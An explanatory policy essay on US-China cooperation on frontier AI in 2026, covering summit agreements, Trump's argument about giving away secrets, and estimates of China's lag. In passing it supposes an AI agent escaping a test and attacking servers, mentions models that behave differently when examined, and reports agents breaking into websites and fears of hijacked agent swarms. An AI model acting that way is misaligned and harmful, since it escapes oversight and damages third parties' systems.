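# Why the United States resists developing frontier AI with China: the argument about giving away secrets

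## What the two governments have refused and what they have agreed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Older AI programs did one job, such as reading number plates, but a single frontier model can write software, translate, answer questions about law or medicine and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese. President Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that the United States was leading and China was second. "Whoever wins SI wins," he added, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's official name for AI since September 2026.

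In that same September, Trump ruled out joint AI work with China because it would mean "giving a lot of secrets" to the only close rival. Yet he also agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to start a government dialogue on AI and to open a line for warning each other of dangerous incidents. "Cooperation on AI" can mean at least five activities, which public debate often treats as one although they require very different amounts of disclosure.

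### Five forms of cooperation

Joint development means two countries building or training AI models together, with shared staff, methods or computing power. For example, an American and a Chinese company might pool their engineers and chips to train one model. The engineers on each side would inevitably see how the other side prepares its data and runs its training. Both sides would also end up with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

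Joint safety research is shared technical work on making AI systems safe, or on checking claims about them, without building a model together. Researchers in Beijing and San Francisco might, for example, design a test for whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is examining it. They would have to share ideas and some experimental results but not the recipe for training the model, though some experiments would reveal more than others.

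In an exchange of testing practice, each side tells the other how it evaluates models before release, without sharing the models themselves. American and Chinese officials could each describe how their testers check whether a new model can break into computer networks, and what result would lead them to advise delaying its release.

An incident channel is a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test at an American company and began attacking servers in China. Washington could use the line to tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing mistook it for a government attack. A government using the line discloses only one event, which the other may already have noticed.

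Agreed limits are promises by both governments not to use AI in certain ways or not to build certain kinds of it. A promise that only a human may decide to fire a nuclear weapon limits use. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would limit development, and would be harder to agree on because each side would want to inspect the other's data centres before trusting it to comply.

### From Lima to Washington, 2024 to September 2026

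The two governments agreed on their first limit before Trump returned to office. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November. The White House announced afterwards that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision and set up no means of checking compliance. Each government could make this promise without telling the other anything about its models.

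AI returned to the presidents' agenda when Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In an essay published ten days later, Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two sides were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he did not think they would be if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then take them to the rest of the world. Bessent treated the American lead as the reason Washington could talk to China, though in September it would serve as a reason to withhold things from China.

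Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were by then at the top of the agenda for Xi's return visit.

American and Chinese teams did the detailed work on the weekend before the summit, when they discussed AI alongside trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called the talks candid and constructive. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

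After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of results, and the two lists nearly match on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. Its fact sheet is reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the same two agreements as its seventh item, under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list omits this and uses "AI" throughout. The word "next" in both documents suggests that the two governments counted their earlier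 talks as a first round.

The dialogue and the channel are the best-documented agreements in the sequence, because both governments put them in writing in almost the same words, but they lack detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. If the channel covers only attacks on infrastructure, the two governments will rarely use it and it will reveal little. Reports of failures inside a laboratory would reveal more, because they would show the other side something about what that laboratory was building. The Chinese list includes a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it does not tie the memorandum to AI.

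CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, though analysts in the article thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. American officials also moved quickly to limit the scope of the talks. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control over the technology. Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

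### Bessent's speech of 10 November

The expected exchange of testing practices became public seven weeks later, on 10 November, about a week before Bessent left for the next summit. He was speaking in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. One sentence in his prepared remarks, as they appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), goes beyond the September documents by saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They also expected to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

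Exchanging testing practices would go further than exchanging "views on risks and benefits", which can stay general. Testing practices include which dangerous abilities a developer looks for, how it looks for them, and what it does when it finds one. But Bessent said only that he expected the exchange. He did not say when it would happen, who would take part or what either side would share. China's published statements on the September and November summits do not mention testing, so for now the exchange rests on the US government's word alone.

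*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, paraphrases Bessent as also saying that the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel, so it was still unfinished six weeks after the summit. He placed the effort within a rivalry that he did not expect to end. He said the dialogue should guard against shared dangers and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about how far the two countries differ.

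### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. Three differing accounts of what they agreed about AI followed.

Bessent gave the most specific one, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two different rules. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first rule would cover even a single drone choosing a single target, while the second would apply only to something like the opening of an offensive.

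Trump gave a broader account at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would hold American companies back and help China. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

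The Chinese account is the most general of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times. The article does not mention military decisions, and the word "should" shows that Xi was expressing a wish, not reporting a result of the meeting.

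VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day, in which they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Without a published text, the understanding on military AI is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement of 2024, even though it is much broader. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted in late November that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

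The second question is harder. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, welcomed the understanding in an interview with VOA but warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds is "involved" in Bessent's sense. China's armed forces, Liao said, want AI so they can decide faster than an opponent, which gives them a reason to keep human review short.

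On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad from which Chinese firms rent computing power. Trump said after the trip that he wanted only older chips to go to China. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, but he saw no conflict with a rule about humans in military operations, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its advantage.

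Cui's reading fits the record. Everything the two governments have announced so far would let them talk, warn each other or promise restraint without showing each other how to build a better model. Trump refused joint development, which would involve showing each other exactly that. Joint safety research falls between these two kinds of cooperation, and neither summit produced an agreement on it. Most of what goes beyond the September documents comes from the American side. The September dialogue was to hold its next exchange in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took that to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,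 tech disputes linger*.

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Form of cooperation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Joint development | Refused | Trump, September 2026 |
| Joint safety research | Not agreed | The September documents provide for an exchange of views, not for research |
| Exchange of testing practice | In words only, from the American side | Bessent "expects" it (10 November); China's summit statements do not mention it |
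| Incident channel | Agreed in writing by both; not known to be in operation | Both governments' September lists; Bessent described it on 10 November as still in preparation |
| Agreed limits on development | In words only, without content | Trump's "joint guardrails" (20 November), which might or might not include such limits |
| Agreed limits on use | In words only | The Lima statement on nuclear weapons (2024); the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which is unwritten and rests on Bessent's account |

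## The argument set out premise by premise

On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Trump dismissed the idea that the two presidents would agree on guardrails for AI. He wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and thought China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He gave his reasons after the summit, to reporters on 26 September and at a public event on 29 September. One was the secrets-transfer argument, which holds that the country ahead in AI should refuse to cooperate because cooperation would give its rival the knowledge that the lead depends on.

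### The remarks of 26 and 29 September

As he left the White House on 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him comparing the warnings about AI to those about global warming, which he also calls a hoax. On China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

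He brought up secrets three days later, at the launch of America.gov, a website for government services. According to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, he said he did not want to "mix it up" with competitors because the United States would then be "giving a lot of secrets that we have" to China. The Chinese, he said, would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know". He also said the contest was entirely between the two countries, with nobody in third place.

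News organisations disagreed about what Trump had turned down. MyJoyOnline reported that he had ruled out a joint venture and opposed any cooperation to develop the technology. Two Reuters reporters at the same event, Alexandra Alper and Courtney Rozen, wrote that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL carried their article as *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, took him to be refusing to cooperate against the risks of AI. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 relayed that report in *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), a title that accuses Trump of slinging mud. Malaysia's The Star interpreted him the same way in its headline, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

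These readings have different practical consequences. American and Chinese scientists could design a test for dangerous models together if Trump refused only joint development, but not if he refused cooperation on safety.

Trump's words apply best to joint development. "Integrate" and "mix it up" describe merging two efforts, and China would gain "immediate" access to American knowledge only if the two sides worked in the same laboratory or on the same code. His government had also just announced a dialogue with China on the risks of AI, which would make little sense if he thought any talk about risk gave secrets away. But nothing in the quoted remarks exempts safety research, and an official who wanted to block it could cite them.

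### Who wants to "stop our progress"

The sentence "What they wanna do is stop our progress," from 26 September, is easy to misread. HotNews.ro's *Trump trage linie în fața Chinei în cursa AI*, a Romanian article based on a Reuters report, places it straight after Trump's remark that he had held an important discussion about SI. A reader could conclude that "they" are the Chinese, and that Xi had tried to use the talks to hold the United States back.

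In the longer quotation in Al Jazeera, "they" are instead critics of AI, most of them presumably American. Just before the sentence, Trump described people who "wanna put on brakes" and who warn that everybody is going to be dead. In an earlier Truth Social post, quoted in Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, he wrote that the same people had predicted deaths from global warming and now said that AI would kill everyone.

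Trump does link these critics to China, which may explain the confusion. On 14 September he blamed the political backlash against AI on a "conspiracy" perpetuated by China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports a weaker claim, that the conspiracy serves only Chinese interests, which would make China its beneficiary rather than its organiser. Neither paper quotes him giving evidence. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded that day by warning against "fear-mongering" and malicious competition.

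Trump complains that the critics, whoever they serve, want to slow American companies down. Three days later, he raised a different objection, the one about secrets.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Put in order, Trump's case about secrets has five premises:

1. The United States leads China in frontier AI.
2. The lead rests on knowledge that China lacks.
3. Cooperation would pass that knowledge on to China.
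4. China would gain more from the exchange than the United States would.
5. Keeping the lead is worth more than what cooperation offers.

The conclusion is that the United States should refuse to cooperate with China on AI. It depends on all five premises, so it applies only to kinds of cooperation for which all five hold. If some kind of cooperation passes on no important knowledge, for instance, the argument gives no reason to refuse it.

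Trump speaks openly and often about the American lead. At the Environmental Protection Agency on 23 July he said the United States was leading China and wanted to keep it that way, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). In September he said it was leading "by a lot", but gave no figure. The size of the lead matters, because a lead of a few weeks would leave little to protect. But even a large lead is not enough to settle the question, since in May Bessent had cited the same lead as the reason Washington could talk to Beijing.

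He only partly states the premise that the American lead rests on knowledge. He says Americans know things the Chinese do not, but a country can know more than its rival and still be ahead for some other reason. His administration acts as if chips explain much of the lead. Its November restrictions on chips in data centres abroad apply to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. If China is behind mainly because it lacks chips, then learning American methods would close only part of the gap, which weakens the premise. But the premise is stronger for methods that get the same result from fewer chips, because those would be worth most to a country that is short of them.

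Trump's most direct claim is that cooperation would pass the knowledge on. He makes it about one kind of cooperation, though, and anyone who applies it to safety work has to show separately that safety work would reveal the same things. An accord he sponsored on the day of his "secrets" remark suggests that it need not. Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House agreement to meet regularly and work out the best safety practices, as 凤凰网 reports. Several of these companies compete fiercely, and each has secrets the others want, yet they evidently expect to discuss safety without giving those secrets away. A defender of Trump can answer that an American company can sue an American competitor that steals from it, and that a leak between them leaves the national lead intact. The accord makes it harder to claim that nobody can discuss safety practices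 without revealing how to build a model, though it does not make China a suitable partner.

Trump leaves his listeners to assume that China would gain more. When he says that a leader does not "open it up to each other", he grants that knowledge would flow both ways, but he never mentions anything the United States might learn. Suppose an American company knows ten useful training methods and a Chinese company knows seven, and five of these are the same. If they share everything, both end up with twelve. The American company has learned two methods but lost its lead of three. That exchange is worth making for someone who cares only about how good American models are, but not for someone who cares about staying ahead. Trump clearly cares about staying ahead, but he does not argue for that priority.

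He comes closest to arguing for it when he explains what the lead is worth. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period," he said in July. On 29 September he added that there would be one winner and one loser, according to 凤凰网. He does not explain in any of these remarks what winning consists of. If the first country to reach some level of AI could then keep every other country down for good, even a small lead would be worth more than anything a government could get in exchange for it. If AI keeps improving indefinitely, a lead of some months is an advantage in trade and in war that has to be renewed every year, and a government could reasonably trade part of it for something else.

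The argument also depends on what the United States would gain from cooperation. Trump assumed in September that it would gain almost nothing, since if the danger is a hoax, there is no safety to gain. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading American AI company, takes the opposite view. He wrote in September that he worried a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months through a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, the Los Angeles Times reports. This is one executive's fear rather than a measured risk. But such a swarm would spread across borders, so both countries could lose at once, which Trump overlooks when he assumes one must win and the other lose.

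By November Trump had moved some way towards Amodei. He told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which had to be managed very carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The next day he spoke of joint guardrails with Xi. He did not withdraw the remark about secrets, and the two positions are compatible, since governments can agree on a guardrail without sharing methods. But anyone who admits that the dangers are real has to accept that cooperation has some benefit and weigh it against the US lead, which Trump has not done in public.

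### Three other arguments for refusal

American officials have other reasons for not working with China on AI, and they often give several together. Each is open to different objections, so answering the worry about secrets may not answer the others.

Trump and his allies argue most often that rules slow down the country in the lead. By Reuters' account, Trump said on 29 September that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. The day before, KSL reports, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that the country needed neither a moratorium nor heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China". Rules could slow the United States down even if it shared no secrets. If both governments capped the computing power used to train a model, Chinese engineers would learn nothing about American methods, but American companies might reach the cap first and have to wait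 while the Chinese caught up.

Johnson, however, was talking about domestic rules, which would bind only American companies. An agreement with China would also bind Chinese companies, which removes part of his objection. The rest depends on how the agreement works. A cap lets the follower catch up, while a rule that slowed both sides in proportion would preserve the gap in ability. Not everyone in the administration opposes regulation. Vice President JD Vance said in September that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly". He was suspicious mainly of AI companies that beg for regulation, which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak.

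Another argument is that China would not keep its word. The secrets-transfer argument would hold even if China honoured every promise, because its engineers cannot forget what they have learned. Distrust is a serious objection to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, because Americans have no obvious way to find out whether a Chinese officer or a Chinese program chose a target. The secrets-transfer argument does not apply to that understanding, because neither side learns any technique from a promise to keep humans involved. In the September remarks that these outlets quote, Trump did not argue that China would break its promises. He said on 29 September that the United States already works with Xi's government "in so many ways", which suggests that he does not consider its word worthless.

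The last argument is one of principle, and it comes in two versions. Vance gave one at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes never pays off in the long term, because such regimes use the technology they export to get inside a country's information infrastructure and take control of it. Vance was concerned about technology flowing out of China to countries that come to depend on it, whereas Trump worries about knowledge flowing into China. A country could follow Vance's advice, buy nothing from China, and still tell Chinese scientists how it tests its models.

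Kratsios gave the other version at the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, when he said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. He was objecting to who would make the rules, and his objection would stand even if the rules were good and gave away no secrets. It applies poorly to an agreement between two governments, which creates no international body and which either government can leave. A year later he warned that the talks with China must not "drift" towards global governance, which implies that he did not think they were global governance already.

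Trump mixes these arguments, and which one he is making sometimes depends on a single word. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him telling the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard quotes the same sentence with "robust" in place of "globalist". "Globalist" would make this an objection to foreign control, like Kratsios's, and leave room for strict American rules, whereas "robust" would make it an objection to strict rules whoever made them. The rest of the sentence, about not letting anything "control and stifle SI", fits either version.

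### Three test cases

Trump's argument fits a joint training run best. Besides getting a copy of the model, the Chinese engineers would see which data the Americans throw away, how they repair a run that starts to fail, and which promising ideas they have tried and abandoned. The United States could not take this knowledge back if relations soured. If it is ahead because of what its engineers know, a joint run would be about the fastest way to lose that lead, and the gain in safety would have to be enormous to justify it.

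Trump's case is strongest against a joint training run, but hardly any of his critics seem to have been asking for one. The calls for cooperation that had grown louder in the weeks before his remarks were for the two countries to deal with the risks of AI together, 凤凰网 reports. They followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had raised fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A telephone warning would reveal far less than joint development. OpenAI's agents have already broken into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If they next broke into the systems of a ministry in Beijing, an American official could call to explain that the attack was an accident and say which network addresses to block. The call would not teach China how to build such an agent, and the American could decline to answer questions about how OpenAI had trained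 it.

So the claim that cooperation passes on the knowledge behind the lead fails for the incident channel. The claim that China would gain more is doubtful too, because the United States would avoid retaliation for an attack it never meant to make. The White House announced the channel, which CBS News called an "AI safety channel" in its headline, on 25 September. The next day Trump told reporters that a leader does not open up. His government evidently saw no conflict between the two positions, and they are consistent if he was refusing only joint development rather than all cooperation on AI.

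The remaining case involves no cooperation. An American company releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download for free. Engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou can have it the same afternoon. They can run it, study it, alter it and train other models on its answers. If Washington had given China the same weights under a treaty, Trump would presumably have called that giving away secrets. But the treaty would at least have required China to give something in return, so by the standard of who gains more, the open release is the worse deal for the United States. A policy of refusing to cooperate with China does nothing to prevent it.

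The case shows that the five premises drawn from Trump's remarks leave out a condition. Cooperation does damage only if it gives China knowledge it would not otherwise get. If the knowledge is already public, the United States protects nothing by refusing to share it and loses whatever China might have offered in exchange.

A defender of the argument can reply that published weights let the Chinese use the finished model but don't include the data and methods that produced it, and that a company will normally keep its best model to itself. Both points are sound, and because of them the argument still applies to joint training runs, where the partner would see exactly those data and methods. But they also imply that a company can choose what it can safely give away and keep the rest. If a company can do that before it publishes something for the whole world, a government can try to do the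 same before it tells China how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

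## What the secrets are and how they already travel

Trump's case depends on two claims, that the United States is ahead in frontier AI and that it is ahead because of what its engineers know. Measurements from 2026 support the first claim, but put the lead at months rather than years. The second is harder to check because "secrets" covers several kinds of knowledge, which leak in different ways and lose their value at different speeds.

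### What a frontier developer knows

A model's weights are a developer's most concentrated secret, because a thief who copies them can use the model without knowing how it was made. But stolen weights lose value as competitors catch up. If Chinese developers match an American model six months after its release, stealing its weights on release day saves them six months, and the saving shrinks to almost nothing as that period runs out.

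Training methods are the techniques a developer uses to build a model, such as how to arrange its parts or how to reward it for good answers. Many can be described in a paragraph, so anyone who has heard one can remember it and take it elsewhere. A rival can also work out a method from hints. If its engineers learn only that an approach succeeded, they already know which of many possible experiments to run. A method probably stays exclusive for months rather than years, because Chinese developers keep matching American results soon after they appear, which would be hard without the same methods or equally good ones.

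Developers also guard their data and their training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises a task and a program scores the result, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix. Nobody can memorise a large dataset, but a rival can rebuild part of it by questioning the finished model, so the data starts to leak once the model goes on sale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese laboratories can also train on the same environments and specialised datasets as American ones at lower cost.

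Secrets about engineering large computing clusters are less famous but stay useful longer. They can remain useful for years because the same problems return with every larger cluster. Training a frontier model means keeping thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks, even though some will fail along the way. Companies record how to do this in software and internal documents. Much of this knowledge applies only to particular hardware, and a company without a comparable cluster could do little with it.

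Some skill exists only in people. An experienced engineer may see from a graph that a training run is about to go wrong without being able to explain how he knows. A rival can get that skill by hiring the engineer or working next to him for months, so joint development would transfer much of it, while a meeting of officials would transfer almost none. China is not short of talent in general. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and more and more of them stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Its engineers are more likely to lack practice with the very largest training runs, because they have fewer chips to practise on.

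### How large the lead is

Many of the published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use over the internet while the company keeps the weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best available open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if statistical near-ties don't count. In April, for example, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6, just above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5).

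The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It used 70 short tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests Chinese developers were catching up. AISI adds that the results don't cover abilities other than hacking.

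The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the two countries' models directly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In April, CAISI had found a larger lag for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two later estimates come from a study of hacking ability published in October, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and from 80,000 Hours in November.

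| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
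| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, November 2026 | Best Chinese with American models, dozens of tests | about 6.5 months |

So the United States leads by roughly half a year. Whether that is leading "by a lot", as Trump put it, depends on what the lead is for. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, treated six to nine months as so little that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding that nobody had a clear answer.

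### Why these lags differ from the gap between the countries

Comparing open models with closed ones only roughly compares China with America. The Chinese company Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its best models to itself, while OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of theirs. This makes little difference in Epoch AI's data from May, because the open Kimi K2.6 outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. The difference could grow. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). While a company holds back a model this way, a measure of open-weight models can miss China's best.

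Release dates cause a bigger distortion. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in house than Z.ai and Moonshot, because the American companies tend to test for months before releasing anything. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it within days. The public sees a lag of four months, but the Chinese engineers were seven months behind. The seven-month lag is the relevant one for an argument about secrets, because the secrets already exist in January.

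The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 95.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test that CAISI built, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42 and 78 percent. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also urges caution about the private tests, because outside companies often run the Chinese models for them and may run them badly.

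Other errors make Chinese models look weaker than they are. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding in a simple standard set-up, without the specialised software that developers train their models to use.

These problems explain how newspapers can report near-parity while government testers see a wide gap. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), based on work by Bloomberg Businessweek, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model in July at a fraction of the cost. In the British and American institutes' hacking tests, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, and the best American models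 got to step 28.5. In another test, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Both reports can be true, because a model can be as good as its rival at building a shop's website, which was Businessweek's own test, and much worse at the hardest tasks.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. That is a difference in performance, not time. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so the science questions and the rewriting task would give quite different percentages for the same two models.

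The lead may have grown again since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that new chip rules and better protection against copying could increase China's lag to nine months, from three to six. It cites an index of many tests on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. But the nine-month figure is a projection, and the index had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat.

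### What one secret is worth

Since the lead is about half a year, a single good secret could be worth as much as all of it. For example, if a Chinese laboratory learned from an American one how to train the same model with half the computing power, it would gain as much time as the field normally needs to make that improvement.

Let g be the factor by which training becomes more efficient in a year. After t years the improvement is g multiplied by itself t times, or g^t. A method that halves the computing power needed doubles efficiency, so it is worth the t for which g^t = 2:

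t = log 2 / log g

Ho and colleagues give a lower and a higher rate in a December 2025 paper. At 3x a year, a discovery that halves the computing power needed is worth t = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. At 6x, t is 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. The faster the field moves, the less any one discovery is worth, because everyone will soon have something as good. A discovery that saves a fifth of the computing power would be worth about 2.4 months at the slower rate and 1.5 at the faster one.

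The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them make the secret look more valuable than it would be in practice:

- The Chinese laboratory does not already have the method or an equivalent. If it has found half of the saving by itself, it gains only the other half.
- The method works together with everything else the laboratory does, and on its chips. Some methods pay off only in very large training runs.
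- The laboratory can use it at once. In reality it has to wait for its next training run.
- Better efficiency is the only source of progress. If the computing power used for training also triples every year, the field advances ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the 7.6 months shrink to 3.8.

The benefit of the leak is also temporary. If the Chinese engineers would have discovered the method themselves five months later, the leak saved them five months. Still, the example supports Trump on an important point, because a lead of half a year is small enough that one or two conversations between the right engineers could remove a good part of it.

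### Channels that need no agreement

Such conversations already take place, and China learns a great deal without any treaty. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones so closely. On those figures, the existing channels save China about seven months, nearly as much as a method that halves the computing power needed would save at the slower rate.

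Publication is the easiest channel. American researchers describe promising techniques in papers and blog posts. According to ChinaTalk, ideas also spread through conversations at house parties in San Francisco. No spy is involved, and the people talking may not know they are giving anything away.

Open weights also carry knowledge, but at present mostly from China to the United States. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. By the following April, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had scored more than ten points higher, so the best Chinese laboratories had little to learn from American open models. Meanwhile, American companies have adopted Chinese models. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase, and describes a San Francisco start-up, Polsia, that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a model from Shanghai. The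 United States may well gain more than China from this exchange of open models.

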